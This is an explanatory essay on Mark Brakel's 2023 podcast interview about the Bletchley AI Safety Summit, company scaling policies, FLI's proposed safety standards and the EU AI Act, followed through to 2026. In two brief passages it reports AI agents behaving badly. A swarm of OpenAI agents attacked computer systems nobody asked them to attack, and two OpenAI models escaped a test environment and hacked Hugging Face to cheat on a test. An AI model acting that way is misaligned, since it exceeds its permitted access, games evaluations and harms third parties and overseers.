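# Mark Brakel on the UK AI Safety Summit and AI policy: the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode of November 2023

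## The interview and the Bletchley Park summit

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the estate in southern England where Allied codebreakers worked during the Second World War. It was the first international summit on AI safety. Mark Brakel attended the summit. He was then director of policy at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from powerful technologies. On the morning of the second day he discussed the summit and wider AI policy with Gus Docker, the host of FLI's podcast. FLI published the 1 hour 49 minute episode, *Mark Brakel on the UK AI Summit*, on 17 November.

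The first twelve minutes cover the summit. Docker then asks whether officials can keep up with AI, raises some common objections to AI policy, and spends most of the next hour on regulation: the European Union's AI Act, how strict the law should be, open-source models, and public funding for safety research. The last twenty minutes or so cover global institutions and autonomous weapons.

Docker told listeners at the outset that he and Brakel are colleagues. Docker raised objections, for instance that law moves too slowly to matter and that the big AI companies want rules that shut out their rivals. But the two shared the starting point of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and late in the conversation Docker remarked that they were assuming AI was advancing quickly and could be dangerous. Brakel came to the subject from diplomacy. According to FLI's staff biography, *Mark Brakel*, he served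 at the Dutch embassy in Iraq and ran FLI's European policy work before taking charge of all its policy work.

The Future of Life Institute had drawn wide attention that March with an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but the laboratories carried on. Even so, Brakel felt that the politics had changed dramatically. He told Docker that if someone had predicted in February that he would be at a government summit on AI safety by November, he would not have taken it seriously.

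By September, FLI's requests had changed. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) has Brakel's name on the cover and includes a draft declaration for the governments to adopt. The draft includes mandatory audits, monitoring of large concentrations of computing power and a first step towards a global agency, but no pause. So when Brakel assessed the summit for Docker, with half of it still to come, he was partly assessing how his own requests had fared.

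### What the summit produced

The best-known result is the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU endorsed on the first day. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) singles out "frontier" AI, meaning models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. The signatories are concerned about deliberate misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Their commitments are much weaker than this warning, since they promise only to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which may differ by country. Apart from a plan to meet again in 2024, the text sets no deadlines, and it imposes no legal duties on companies.

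Brakel called this shared acknowledgement of catastrophic risk a milestone. He was also pleased that the United States would set up an AI safety institute, a government body to test advanced models and research their risks. Britain had announced its own the week before. Brakel took this as a sign that governments were starting to do safety research themselves.

The summit's most practical result came too late to be discussed in the interview. On the second day, ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The tests would look for dangers to national security, public safety and society. Governments would invest in testing capacity "depending on their circumstances". The statement has no provision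 for models that do badly.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) adds one more product, a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI under Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. Set beside FLI's main requests, the outcome looks like this:

| What FLI asked for in September 2023 | What happened at Bletchley |
|---|---|
| Invite all the major AI powers, including China | Granted. China came and endorsed the declaration |
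| Have British embassies hold briefings on AI safety | Granted at least in Washington, where Brakel attended one |
| Get companies to submit their safety plans beforehand | Largely granted. Seven developers published safety policies on 27 October |
| Meet again in six months, and every six months after that | Granted for the first year only |
| Spend more public money on safety research | Granted in part, through the new institutes |
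| Require independent audits before the release of dangerous models | Refused. The testing agreement is voluntary |
| Commit to national rules on liability, computing power and open-source models | Refused |
| Set up a working group to design a global agency | Refused. The declaration relies on existing forums |

The British hosts could grant most of the successful requests on their own. The audits and the national rules needed legislation in many countries, so it would be unfair to fault a two-day meeting for not delivering them. The failure to set up the working group is more telling, because the group would only have required drafting a blueprint, and the delegates could have agreed to it that afternoon.

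According to the chair's summary, several participants at the summit thought that voluntary commitments would need a legal footing "in due course". The summary also records a suggestion that developers should in some circumstances have to prove a model safe before deploying it. The participants left these ideas for the later summits in South Korea and France.

Brakel said that all the pomp and ceremony "doesn't create enforcement agencies or hard law", and that the next summit would have to show whether governments could reach hard international agreements. He thought people could be pleased but shouldn't celebrate everything yet.

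*The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, was less favourable. It presents the declaration as a jumble of platitudes that adds nothing concrete to what governments had already agreed elsewhere. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, so even agreement between China and the United States on AI was hardly new. The commentary suggests that the testing agreement might have more substance if the companies really cooperated.

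The critic is right about commitments, and Brakel's own caveat concedes most of the point. But Brakel was praising governments for putting the possibility of catastrophe in writing, which was not certain to happen given who was there. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* describes a divided gathering, to which Meta sent its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and its head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, to argue that the dangers were fairly mild. The value of the warning would depend on what governments did with it.

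### China on the second day

FLI had pressed hard for China's presence. Brakel argued that misuse and loss of control threaten everyone, so governments can look for common ground on those risks even if they disagree on much else in AI policy. He told Docker that China had been welcome only on the first day until about three days earlier, but could now attend the second as well. He thought the second day mattered more in many ways, because the group was smaller and Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, would chair it.

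Britain never acknowledged this. It left China off its list of "like-minded" participants for the second day, and the Chinese delegate, Vice Minister of Science and Technology Wu Zhaohui, appeared in neither the official handshakes nor the group photograph. When a journalist asked Sunak why China had been shut out, he didn't answer directly. On 3 November, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023), the Chinese science ministry said that Wu had been there. Brakel was therefore right a day before the press reported it, although the episode came out two weeks after the news.

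Brakel wanted China and the United States in the same room so that their rules might converge, and he hoped to avoid two or three separate processes, each with its own bloc of countries. He emphasized that the two countries had shared a stage on the first day, which he doubted would have happened at a summit in Beijing or Washington, but China did not back the testing agreement.

It isn't clear why China didn't sign the agreement, and the Chinese ministry declined to tell Reuters. Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, had said on the first day that some sessions were for like-minded countries and that it might not be appropriate for China to join them. So China may have turned the agreement down, or it may never have had a real chance to sign it. Either way, the first practical cooperation to come out of Bletchley was among the United States, its allies and a few partners, which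 is close to what Brakel had hoped to avoid.

### From Bletchley to Geneva

Much of Brakel's optimism rested on the promise of more summits. He said Bletchley was the start of a process that would continue in South Korea in six months, France in a year, and perhaps Canada in eighteen months, if a rumour he had heard that morning was true. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) describes a more modest plan, in which South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual summit" and France would host the next in-person summit.

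Docker was warier and brought up climate change, on which governments had talked a great deal but, in Docker's opinion, done too little. Brakel answered that AI had once been a topic for expert civil servants but now reached heads of government, and guessed that it was among their top five issues.

The summits continued but became less frequent. South Korea held its summit in Seoul in May 2024, the month FLI had proposed. The Paris summit followed nine months later, on 10 and 11 February 2025, and the New Delhi summit a year after that, in February 2026. Canada did not host one. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, sixteen months after New Delhi. Governments met three times between Bletchley and the end of 2026, half as often as FLI's timetable had proposed. In its *FLI Recommendations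 for the AI Action Summit* (2025), written for Paris, FLI had itself reduced its request to "a regular cadence", on the grounds that AI development cycles were getting shorter.

The subject of the summits changed too. The Paris meeting was called the "AI Action Summit", and spending plans filled its main stage, according to an analysis from CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy. Britain, which had founded the series fifteen months earlier, refused to sign the closing statement, as did the United States. They objected that the text would slow innovation and did too little on security.

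The New Delhi summit went further in the same direction. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "risk" or "safety". The summit drew 300,000 visitors, compared with about 150 representatives at Bletchley, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) likens it to a trade show. Fortune described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

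Around 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi text, this time including the United States, Britain and China. That was about three times as many as at Bletchley, and nominally the broad participation FLI had wanted, but it is hard to see what any of them gave up by signing. The United States endorsed the declaration even though Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the same summit that the country totally rejects global governance of AI.

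The summit series continued to produce results after 2023. In Seoul, 16 companies from Asia, Europe, the Middle East and the Americas signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Bengio's group delivered an interim report there and a full one, the *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025, with the backing of 30 countries, the UN and the EU. Bengio presented a new edition in New Delhi. Several of the safety institutes formed a network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. All of this grew out of Bletchley, and much of it might have come later or not at all without the summits.

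The series has not become the standing process that Brakel described. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), including Bengio, note that each host still sets its own agenda and that the secretariat is ad hoc. They want a permanent secretariat and a separate track for frontier AI, so that the growing public event does not crowd out work on the most advanced models. FLI had proposed a similar two-track plan before the Paris summit.

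The American and British institutes have lasted better than the summits' focus on safety, though both have been renamed. The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and as of March 2026 it still convened the international network. The British institute is now the AI Security Institute, and it has probably done more than any other body to carry out what the governments agreed at Bletchley. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release, and count similar bodies in ten other countries.

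The institute's powers have changed little since 2023. At Bletchley, the companies promised to let it test their models before release, and no law has since required them to do so. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on the companies' goodwill, and that its access has been under threat.

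## Why Brakel wanted binding rules for AI companies

The responsible scaling policy, a popular proposal at Bletchley for governing AI, also relied on company goodwill. In such a policy, a company publicly promises to add safeguards to a model, or hold it back, when it reaches set levels of dangerous capability. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Brakel said the idea gained a lot of ground before the summit but then did "a bit of a belly flop", because critics pointed out that calling scaling responsible doesn't make it safe. He agreed with them, though he didn't think the policies were useless.

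### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic (2023) published the best-known of these policies that September. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A chess program, for example, is at ASL-1. Anthropic put its Claude 2 model at ASL-2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to help someone build a bioweapon, for example. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone. Anthropic's examples of a catastrophe were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

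Each level above the first came with security measures and safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, calls this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

Brakel called the commitment helpful and thought it would show lawmakers where to set rules. He described it as depending on independent verification, which was too generous, since Anthropic ran the tests itself with some outside help. His main complaint was that the approach was very narrow. It doesn't require anyone to register a model with the state, and it doesn't settle who is liable if a model causes massive harm.

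He also worried about competition. He said people at these companies might be sincerely committed to safety, but a company has to make a profit to survive, which limits what it can give up while its rivals carry on. He suspected that the companies themselves would prefer rules that bind everyone.

Docker presented the defenders' argument that stricter regulation might be better but wasn't politically feasible. Brakel answered that the politics was changing too quickly to settle for the "absolute lowest common denominator" and that advocates had an obligation to be ambitious.

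### What happened to the promise

The policy had some success. In its own review, Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and considered the burden reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the original.

Anthropic also loosened its policy over time, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024 it gave up a fixed safety margin in its tests, and in March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. On 24 February 2026 it dropped its unilateral promise to pause.

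Anthropic gave several reasons. It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The highest levels would also require security that no company could achieve alone. Above all, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world might be less safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

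The new promises depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has a very capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its rivals at that level have good safeguards, it will delay until it matches them. It may pause in other cases, but it doesn't promise to.

Brakel's prediction held up well. He had expected the pressure to come from profit, whereas Anthropic cited the safety of the whole industry. In both accounts, a company can't keep a promise that puts it at a disadvantage if its rivals haven't made the same one. Anthropic even conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The 2023 policy allowed exceptions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, but not for ordinary competition.

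The pragmatists were right about the politics, at least in Washington, where the momentum Brakel was counting on didn't last. Their modest approach also led to some of the law he wanted. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company policies were a foundation for rules in California, New York and the EU.

By November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was arguing much as Brakel had. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports Amodei's warning that a single company acting unsafely could endanger the public, however safely the others behave. Amodei wants testing to be compulsory and the government to be able to block both the training and the release of dangerous models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if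 they comply with the new rules. Amodei still rejects a general halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

### FLI's alternative

FLI had published its own scheme, the Safety Standards Policy (SSP), just before the summit. Future of Life Institute's *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023) takes its descriptions of the first three levels largely from Anthropic, but has public authorities make the decisions. It also adds triggers based on training compute, measured in computing operations (FLOP). A model moves up a level if it meets any one trigger.

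| Level | Triggers | Duty before training | Duty before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | None: no meaningful risk of catastrophe | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities | Register with the national authority | Undergo safety audits by the authorities wherever people can use the model |
| ASL-3 | 10^26 FLOP; a substantial rise in the risk of catastrophic misuse; low-level autonomy; or "very capable" status under the EU's AI Act | Get the national authority to approve a safety plan | Get the authorities wherever people can use the model to accept a numerical estimate that keeps the risk of major harm below a set limit |
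| ASL-4 | 10^27 FLOP, or the potential to enable artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Get an international agency to approve a safety plan | Give the agency a formal proof that the model is, among other things, controllable and aligned with human values |

FLI used "AGI" to mean AI that can do all economically valuable mental work as well as a human expert. Developers of any model above ASL-1 would be liable for harm it contributed to, even if someone had stolen or altered it. FLI also wanted an immediate pause on all systems that didn't meet the standards while governments wrote those standards into law. Its summit recommendations had not included a pause, and this one was narrower than the one it had called for earlier.

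Suppose a company plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Under the SSP, that amount of compute alone puts the model at level 3, because it is twice the threshold. The company needs approval for its safety plan before training starts. Before release, it must estimate the probability of major harm and get that estimate accepted in every country where the model will be available. If the model showed the potential to enable AGI, it would move to level 4, even though it used only a fifth of the compute that triggers that level.

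Anthropic's 2023 policy requires the company to test for dangerous abilities every three months and whenever "effective compute", which also counts improvements in training methods, has grown fourfold. The policy attaches no special meaning to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Say Anthropic trains a model with that much compute, the last model it tested took 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and its methods haven't changed. The next test is then due at 4 × 2.5 × 10^25 = 10^26 FLOP, halfway through the run. If it finds no warning signs, training continues, and the finished model has twice the compute of the version tested, well within the sixfold safety margin that Anthropic was aiming for. If it finds warning signs, Anthropic must pause unless its ASL-3 security is ready. The company may resume if a closer look shows that the test was too cautious, and none of these decisions needs an outside authority's approval.

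Under the SSP, the maker of a harmless model would therefore lose a good deal of time. But if a company misjudged its own tests, someone else would have a chance to catch the mistake.

FLI's scorecard compares 17 proposals on 12 criteria that FLI chose. Unsurprisingly, the SSP meets eleven of them, while Anthropic's policy meets five. The SSP fails only on "compute limits", which FLI credited to just four proposals. Yet when Docker asked about limits on training runs, Brakel spoke of "sort of a hard cap for the highest tier". It isn't clear whether he meant the SSP or other proposals. In practice, level 4 of the SSP may have differed little from a hard cap, because it required formal proof that a system shares human values, and nobody in 2023 knew how to prove that for a large model. Until the international agency existed, a level 4 system would also have needed approval from the UN Security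 Council, where any of five countries can use a veto.

When Docker pointed out that better hardware might one day let people train a model like GPT-4 on a gaming PC, Brakel agreed that compute limits wouldn't last. He wanted them to allow time to pass laws and educate policymakers. He suggested that, as a first step, governments should find out who has large amounts of computing power, and that manufacturers might build advanced chips that can be shut off remotely. He noted that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had already agreed to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Docker added that very few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines used to make them, so governments would have to step in at only a few places.

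Brakel wanted a slowdown to give governments time. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. That is a fair point about research, but it doesn't address Brakel's reason. Amodei now wants to slow down too. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, he prefers pauses in training to limits on compute because pauses reward companies for making their models safer.

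### Objections to regulation

Docker's first challenge was that law is too slow to matter. Brakel admitted that very harmful AI might arrive before the rules did, but he thought it irrational to give up for that reason. He said governments had to start early because they need time to deliberate, hire experts and set up departments. He was frustrated with people in AI safety who had wanted to do research for a few more years and call the government once systems became dangerous.

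This is a good argument for starting early, but it doesn't show that governments will finish in time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Stanton reports that federal legislation had largely stalled. As a partial remedy, Brakel suggested writing laws in broad terms so that lawmakers wouldn't have to start over for each new risk.

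Docker then asked whether governments were rushing to regulate before they understood the risks. Later evidence complicates FLI's case, because if Anthropic couldn't tell whether its own models had crossed its thresholds, regulators using nearly the same thresholds would have had the same trouble. The SSP addressed this by putting the burden of proof on the developer, so an unclear result would mean no approval. That is safer, but it could delay harmless models for years.

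Brakel himself answered that people would give up less by delaying than they feared. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had been hugely important to biology despite being far smaller than the leading chatbots. If narrow systems could deliver most of the benefits in fields like medicine and transport, governments could restrict the riskiest general systems and still get those benefits. That way, he said, you could "have your cake and eat it". The Future of Life Institute argued this more carefully, counting language models that boost productivity as safe commercial AI too and calling only the pursuit of AGI unnecessary.

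The argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. The large language models whose growth Brakel was willing to slow have since become useful for much more than conversation. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that four years earlier AI models could hardly produce a coherent line of code, but that they now wrote most of the code at the major AI companies and had made similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. A strict limit at 10^27 FLOP might well have delayed some of these gains, though they don't make narrow systems like AlphaFold redundant.

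General ability has also brought new dangers. Amodei's September essay was partly a response to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Brakel admitted that regulation might delay some benefits, but the trade-off is now harder than he made it sound.

He took more seriously the next objection, that big AI companies want regulation to shut out competitors. He compared AI to medicine, where your grandmother can no longer sell a potion and claim it cures people. Licensing has concentrated the drug industry, but society accepts this because the products are safer. He thought AI needed a similar balance, with some entities the public can hold responsible.

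The comparison is reasonable, but the SSP shows why small companies might worry. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at the second level, which has no compute trigger, and thought the other leading language models of 2023 probably belonged there too. A start-up with such a model would have faced audits in every country where it had users, and OpenAI could afford those audits much more easily. Lawfare notes that Amodei, whose company also faces accusations of regulatory capture, has repeatedly called for rules that spare smaller developers.

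The last objection was that bad regulations are hard to get rid of. Brakel thought it would be worse to pass rules that were too weak, because once a country has an AI law, few politicians will want to spend years on a second version that brings them no attention. If the rules are too strict, he argued, society loses some benefits for a time, perhaps even a couple of decades, and then rolls the rules back. He thought people should tolerate some delay if there was a substantial risk of extinction.

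That conclusion depends heavily on how large the risk is. Many people would die if medical progress were delayed by decades, and Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Brakel's reasoning is persuasive for the few systems that might cause a catastrophe, but much less persuasive for AI in general.

### Making companies disclose risks

Brakel's favourite regulatory tool, which was simpler than the SSP, was a legal requirement for companies to identify and publish the risks of their products. He said Facebook had known that its newsfeed algorithm was harming the mental health of girls and young women but never told the public. (The research that former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 was mostly about Instagram, which Facebook owns, and relied on what teenagers reported about themselves.) With a public list of risks, journalists and policymakers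 could at least have started asking questions.

He thought AI companies were clearly able to write such lists, because their terms of use already forbid things like political campaigning. But a company's lawyer would advise against a full list, since it would prove in court that the company had known about the danger. Brakel therefore wanted disclosure to be compulsory.

Docker assumed that liability would enforce the rule. Brakel wanted liability too, but he hoped that concern for their reputations would be the main pressure on companies. He thought a company that had to announce a danger publicly would tell its safety team "to work twice as hard", because it wants customers to trust its products and fears a public relations disaster.

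Anthropic has since tried a voluntary version, promising to publish a risk report every three to six months and to admit when a model poses significant risks. But it decides what to redact, and it has to bring in an outside reviewer only in limited circumstances, such as when a report on a very capable model leaves out important information.

There is some evidence that a reputation for caution helps an AI company. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and its shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Amodei also says that rival companies take an interest in a safety practice once job candidates cite it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. However, Anthropic had what Nolan calls a blockbuster stock market debut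 despite a public statement days earlier that it was unsafe.

FLI has tried to create some of this pressure itself. Its AI Safety Index, started in December 2024, grades the leading companies on their safety practices, and no company scored above a C+ in 2025.

Concern for reputation probably restrains a company most when its own customers are at risk. A parent may keep a child off a harmful app, but a business that wants help with its software has little reason to change supplier because a model might help a terrorist. When the risk falls on other people, disclosure is not enough without an authority that can act on what the company reveals.

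### Models that anyone can download

Brakel said open-source AI was possibly the toughest question in AI governance. He meant open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A developer can't recall such a model, and users can remove its safeguards with a little further training. Anthropic estimated in 2023 that this further training would cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and warned that an ASL-3 model might never pass its safety tests if the company released the weights.

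Brakel argued that some models shouldn't spread at all. American nuclear physicists aren't free to share how to build a bomb, and he thought the most dangerous models needed similar restrictions. He feared that North Korea might use one to attack critical infrastructure, or that a terrorist group might use one to develop a bioweapon. Most open models would face no restrictions, so he expected more agreement than the heated debate suggested.

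He was also suspicious of Meta, then the leading American champion of open models. He recommended a paper that Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, had written with two colleagues. In his summary, Meta could get outside developers to improve its models for free and then build its own products on their work. It could also escape regulation by using the friendly image of open-source software as the work of a lone programmer fighting big tech. Meta's motives, which may well have been commercial, don't determine whether releasing a particular model is dangerous. People outside the United States and China benefit from a free model whatever its maker's reasons.

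Docker worried that restrictions would leave one or two companies in control, perhaps in partnership with a government. Brakel admitted that "you can't exactly have it both ways". He proposed developing the most powerful models in an international laboratory under democratic oversight, but no such laboratory exists. Without one, limits on open models would strengthen the companies whose power he wanted to check.

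The best open-weight models in December 2026 are Chinese, and they are months behind the best closed ones. This weakens the comparison with nuclear secrets, because Western governments can't keep a secret that Chinese companies are free to publish. If the United States restricted open models without China's agreement, American companies would have to stop releasing them, but people everywhere could still download the Chinese ones. The restriction would probably delay the spread of a dangerous ability only by the months that Chinese developers need to catch up.

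## The EU AI Act and the prospects for US law

In November 2023 the European Union was close to passing the kind of binding law Brakel wanted. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, around the time Brakel joined FLI. By the time of the interview, the European Parliament and the member states were negotiating the final text.

### How the Act sorts AI

Brakel explained to Docker that the Act sorts AI mainly by use. It bans a few uses outright. For example, Copenhagen couldn't run a scoring system that deducted ten points for crossing a red light and added five for looking after an elderly relative. The Act allows "high-risk" uses, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure, but the company has to show what data it used, what it did about bias, and what risks it found and reduced. Most other uses carry light duties or none. The Act hardly touches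 the AI in Google Maps, and people who generate images with AI only have to disclose that they did.

The final law kept this structure. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Brakel had given police use of biometric identification as an example of high risk. The Act bans the police from using it in real time in public places, with some exceptions, and treats most other remote identification as high-risk.

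### The hospital's chatbot

Sorting AI systems by use works badly for a model like GPT-4, which has no single use. Brakel gave the example of a hospital that builds a chatbot on GPT-4 to communicate with its patients. Under the original proposal, he said, the hospital would have been liable for everything the chatbot said, "even though you might not understand what application you have bought".

If the chatbot sometimes recommended a dangerous dose of a drug, the hospital could add a warning or switch it off, but it couldn't inspect the training data or retrain the model. OpenAI could do both, and its fix would help every hospital that uses the model. A law that regulated only the hospitals would leave each of them to test the same model with far less expertise than its maker. FLI had therefore argued from the beginning that the developer should have to identify the model's risks.

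Under the final Act, OpenAI has to give technical documentation to anyone who builds on its model, while the hospital remains responsible for its own chatbot and has to tell patients that they are talking to a machine. If the chatbot decides which emergency patients to treat first, it counts as high-risk and the hospital has more duties. A hospital that trains the model further doesn't automatically take on OpenAI's duties, because, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, not every modification creates a new model.

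The Act doesn't settle who would compensate an injured patient. The Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### The dispute of November 2023

Brakel told Docker that the Act now put responsibility in the right place, but a week later that part of the law nearly collapsed. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*, Germany, France and Italy suddenly opposed any regulation of "foundation models", then the usual name for general-purpose models. Parliament's representatives reportedly left a meeting on 9 November two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

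The three governments then proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish "model cards" describing what their models could and couldn't do, and would at first face no penalties for breaking the code. The Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) reported the governments' argument that the risks lay in how people applied AI. Under their plan, the law would have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

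Their argument is sound for a hiring tool, which harms people only when an employer uses it, but weaker for a model that can break into computers. In July 2026, Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test. This happened without any hospital or employer having applied the models to anything. The Act mostly exempts testing before release, but it makes developers of the most powerful models assess risks that arise during development.

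The dispute also complicates Brakel's account of lobbying. He blamed the Act's delays and exemptions mostly on the big American companies. But Meyer (2023) pointed out in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the governments probably had domestic motives. Germany was promoting Aleph Alpha, a local AI company, and France had Mistral, where a former digital minister close to President Macron led the lobbying. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, argued with the former minister about it in public.

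Spain, which chaired the member states' side of the talks, tried to mediate, and negotiators reached a deal on 9 December. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 with binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. The three governments got their code, but only as one way of complying with the law. A developer that rejects it must show that it complies by other means.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This threshold is a tenth of the compute that triggered level 3 of FLI's own proposal, the SSP. The Commission can also add models below this threshold and change the threshold as technology improves. Developers must test these models, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

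### Exports, armies and fines

Brakel thought it was a mistake that the Act covered only AI sold in Europe. A company in Slovakia could sell a surveillance system to Uganda without following any of the rules, and he worried that such exports would help authoritarian governments. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), a copy of the law, shows that the final text applies to companies that put AI on the EU market and to foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the EU. It still doesn't protect Ugandans from a system exported by a Slovak company.

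Brakel defended the exemption for military AI because he doubted that EU members could have agreed on any rules for it. The final Act also gives a legal reason, that international law is better suited to regulating lethal force. The exemption also covers national security, but a system sold for both military and civilian purposes has to comply, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*.

Brakel said the Act had enforcement power because companies could be fined "4% to 6%" of annual turnover. Those were the figures for the more serious offences in the original proposal. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* gives the final maximum as 7% for banned practices, but 3% for breaches by developers of general-purpose models. For such a breach, a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined at most €600 million, instead of the €800 million to €1.2 billion that Brakel's figures imply.

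He also said that larger companies would face larger fines. That is true in absolute terms, but the limit for model developers is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of it. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it would probably fine the start-up much less.

### Audits and "evals"

Docker had heard complaints that the Act relied too little on outside checks. Brakel agreed. The draft required third-party audits for only a few uses, and he wanted them for GPT-4 and anything more powerful.

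This led Brakel to criticize the word "eval", the AI safety community's shorthand for an evaluation of a model, which he hoped would soon fall out of use. He said that he could evaluate someone's height without having evaluated the right thing. In an audit, as in finance, an independent body checks a company against set criteria. Docker replied that someone still has to develop those criteria, and that research on evaluations could supply them. Brakel agreed and called the research very important, but he was concerned that an evaluator without official status can't make a company meet a standard or punish it for failing.

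Britain's AI Security Institute illustrates Brakel's worry, since it has skilled evaluators but relies on companies' goodwill. Docker's point has turned out to matter just as much. The EU later had to delay a large part of the Act because the technical standards for checking high-risk systems weren't ready.

Finance is also a less reassuring model than Brakel suggested. Companies usually pay their own auditors, and the German payments company Wirecard passed its audits for years before it admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion was missing.

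The final Act doesn't require the audits Brakel wanted. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, developers of models with systemic risk evaluate their own models. The code of practice calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases, but signing it is voluntary. Google and OpenAI agreed to sign and Meta refused, according to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*. However, the Commission can demand access to a model to run its own evaluation and fine a developer that refuses, a power Brakel thought ordinary evaluators lacked.

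### Enforcing the Act

The Act's duties have taken effect in stages, and in 2026 the EU changed the timetable. The law firm Cooley sets out the new dates:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; new disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
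| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing (originally August 2026) |
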